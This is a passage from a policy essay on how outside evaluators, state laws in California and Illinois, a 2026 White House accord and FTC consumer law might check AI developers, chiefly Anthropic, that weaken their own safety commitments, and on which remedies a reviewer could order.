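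METR could use its access to compare an old safeguard with its replacement and publish the result. Anthropic's description of the arrangement doesn't forbid this, but it also doesn't require METR to do it or Anthropic to act on the findings. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

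The point about authority is hard to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors get their powers from the law. The point about independence is less decisive. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, yet it has also published findings that were awkward for Anthropic, such as how close the company was to its research threshold. METR can therefore provide useful outside reports even though it can't enforce anything.

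In November, Amodei proposed a federal law that would include audits and embedded evaluators. A law could stop a company from ending an evaluator's access after an unwelcome finding. The evaluator could apply a non-regression requirement only if the law also directed them to examine revisions.

### Penalties and audits under state law

Under California's SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework is liable for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a developer at the law's revenue threshold of $500 million, the maximum penalty for one violation would be 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The Attorney General must sue to collect it.

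The penalty applies only to breaches of the framework currently in force. A company breaches its framework if it secretly skips promised testing, but not if it deletes the promise first. The penalty therefore also gives a company a reason to revise its framework before breaking a promise in it.

SB 53 probably doesn't make the RSP enforceable, because Anthropic uses a separate document to comply with the statute. The Attorney General could enforce the RSP only if a court treated it as part of the legally required framework.

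Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Act has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. Neither California nor New York requires such audits.

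Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the auditor checks compliance with the Act's framework requirements. The law firm Akerman, writing before the governor signed the bill, described the audit as checking whether developers follow their stated protocols. Neither description includes judging whether the previous year's protocols were better.

Some of the Act's requirements do apply to revisions. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), developers must publicly justify material changes, as in California. An auditor could presumably object if the justification was missing. The Act also lists subjects that every framework must cover, including the security of unreleased model weights. A developer couldn't delete its whole section on security, but it could probably replace a demanding standard with a weaker one. Readers may be able to spot such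 a change by comparing the published audits from one year to the next.

Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the Act, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, so outsiders can't use it to challenge a revision themselves. New York's RAISE Act also bars private lawsuits. California allows covered employees to sue over retaliation, but not to contest a lawful change.

Two California bills from 2025 took other approaches to outside review. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. Such an organisation could have refused to certify a developer that weakened its safeguards, but it would have applied its own standards rather than the developer's earlier framework. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their conduct and a way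 for the public to report misconduct. The register could have made auditors more trustworthy, but it would not have determined what they should audit.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* points out that it isn't legally enforceable.

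The companies agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls on their models, an internal team that tests those controls, an independent outside evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the evaluator assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". If a company has abolished a control, the evaluator can't assess it and may find that all the remaining controls work as intended.

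The board committee may be more useful, because directors can overrule managers. It receives the evaluators' reports and must make sure the company fixes the problems they identify. But the accord gives the committee no rule for deciding whether a revised framework is a problem. The accord also sets no common testing method and creates no government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories agreed to develop shared standards and acknowledged that legislation might later make sense, so they could still add a rule on revisions.

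### Broken promises and consumer law

The FTC can act against a company that deceives consumers with a promise, even if no law required the company to make it. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which cause or are likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

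The FTC used both powers in its 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. Gateway's privacy policy said it wouldn't sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 it began renting the information, including the age range and gender of customers' children, to marketers. It later rewrote the policy to allow this and applied the new terms to information it had collected under the old ones.

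The FTC alleged that the original promise was false and that Gateway had also deceived customers by making the change without the notice it had said it would give. It treated the retroactive use of the new terms as unfair. In the settlement, Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and agreed not to share the older information unless customers actively consented. This in effect preserved the old promise for everyone who had given information while it applied.

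Some of this applies to AI safety. If a developer advertises outside testing and secretly stops it, the FTC could argue that the developer deceived customers who chose the product because of the testing. The same could apply if a developer promises to announce changes to its framework and then makes one in secret. The closest parallel to Gateway's retroactive change would be a case where a business pays for a year's access because the developer promises to test every update, and the developer stops testing after three months.

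The pause commitment is a much harder case. Anthropic announced that it was withdrawing the commitment, and Karnofsky points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy. The change concerned future models, so Anthropic wasn't applying new terms to something customers had already given it. A customer who disliked the new policy could leave.

The people most at risk from a catastrophe may never have been customers or read the policy. The FTC might instead call the change unfair, since those people couldn't avoid the harm. But it would then have to show that the revision was likely to cause substantial injury, which again raises the problem of measuring how much protection an AI safeguard gives. Gateway's remedy of asking customers to consent to a new use of their own addresses doesn't fit either, because customers can't consent to a greater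 risk of a pandemic on everyone else's behalf.

*Gateway* was also a settlement, so no court ruled on the FTC's theory, and the order bound only Gateway. The FTC would take a substantial legal risk by trying to extend the theory from personal data to a safety framework.

### What a reviewer could order

If a revision failed the test, the most obvious remedy would be an order to restore the old text. This works well when the old safeguard still exists, as with a filter the company has only just switched off, but badly after the company has released a model's weights or moved the staff who ran the safeguard to other jobs. The company could also revise the text again the next day, unless the order barred it.

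Delaying the revision would avoid some of these problems, because the old safeguard would stay in place while outsiders examined the new one. A 30-day wait would have kept Anthropic's stricter security standard in force until 13 June 2025, three weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4. The company would have had to meet that standard when it released the model or admit that it was relying on interim measures. Changes that clearly strengthen protection could take effect at once.

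Version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP slightly weakened its notice rule by letting the company publish revisions on the day they take effect instead of beforehand.

The mildest remedy is a published finding that protection has fallen. Anyone can compare the old and new wording, since Anthropic keeps past versions of the RSP online and archives former Roadmap goals with their original text. An evaluator with METR's access could also examine how well the safeguards worked. The finding wouldn't bind the company, but it would give directors, customers and legislators a judgement that the company hadn't written.

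Anthropic could combine these remedies without waiting for a law. Before making any revision that weakens a commitment, it could be required by its own rules to have an outside reviewer compare the old and new versions, wait for the reviewer to finish, and get the trust's approval if the reviewer finds a loss. The trust already approves some Risk Reports, so this would extend an existing role. To stop the board from deleting the new rule on its own, Anthropic would also have to require the trust's consent for that, preferably in its corporate charter.

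### Would enforcement discourage promises?

If officials can enforce voluntary promises, those promises become a kind of law that each company writes for itself, and a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise very little. This is a more specific version of the worry that a ban on weakening commitments deters companies from making new ones.

Anthropic's separate compliance framework offers some support for the objection. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the framework has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. Anthropic says instead that it separated the framework from the RSP to keep the RSP focused on the worst risks, though both explanations could be true.

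Legislators can limit this problem by specifying what an enforceable framework must contain, as Illinois has begun to do. A company then can't escape the law by promising almost nothing. But the more they specify, the less the framework depends on the company's own promises and the more it resembles ordinary regulation.

A company that faces a large fine for ever withdrawing a promise that goes beyond the legal minimum has a good reason not to make it. The prospect of only a short delay and a critical report would discourage such promises much less. But these milder remedies wouldn't guarantee equal protection, because a determined company could accept the criticism and go ahead.
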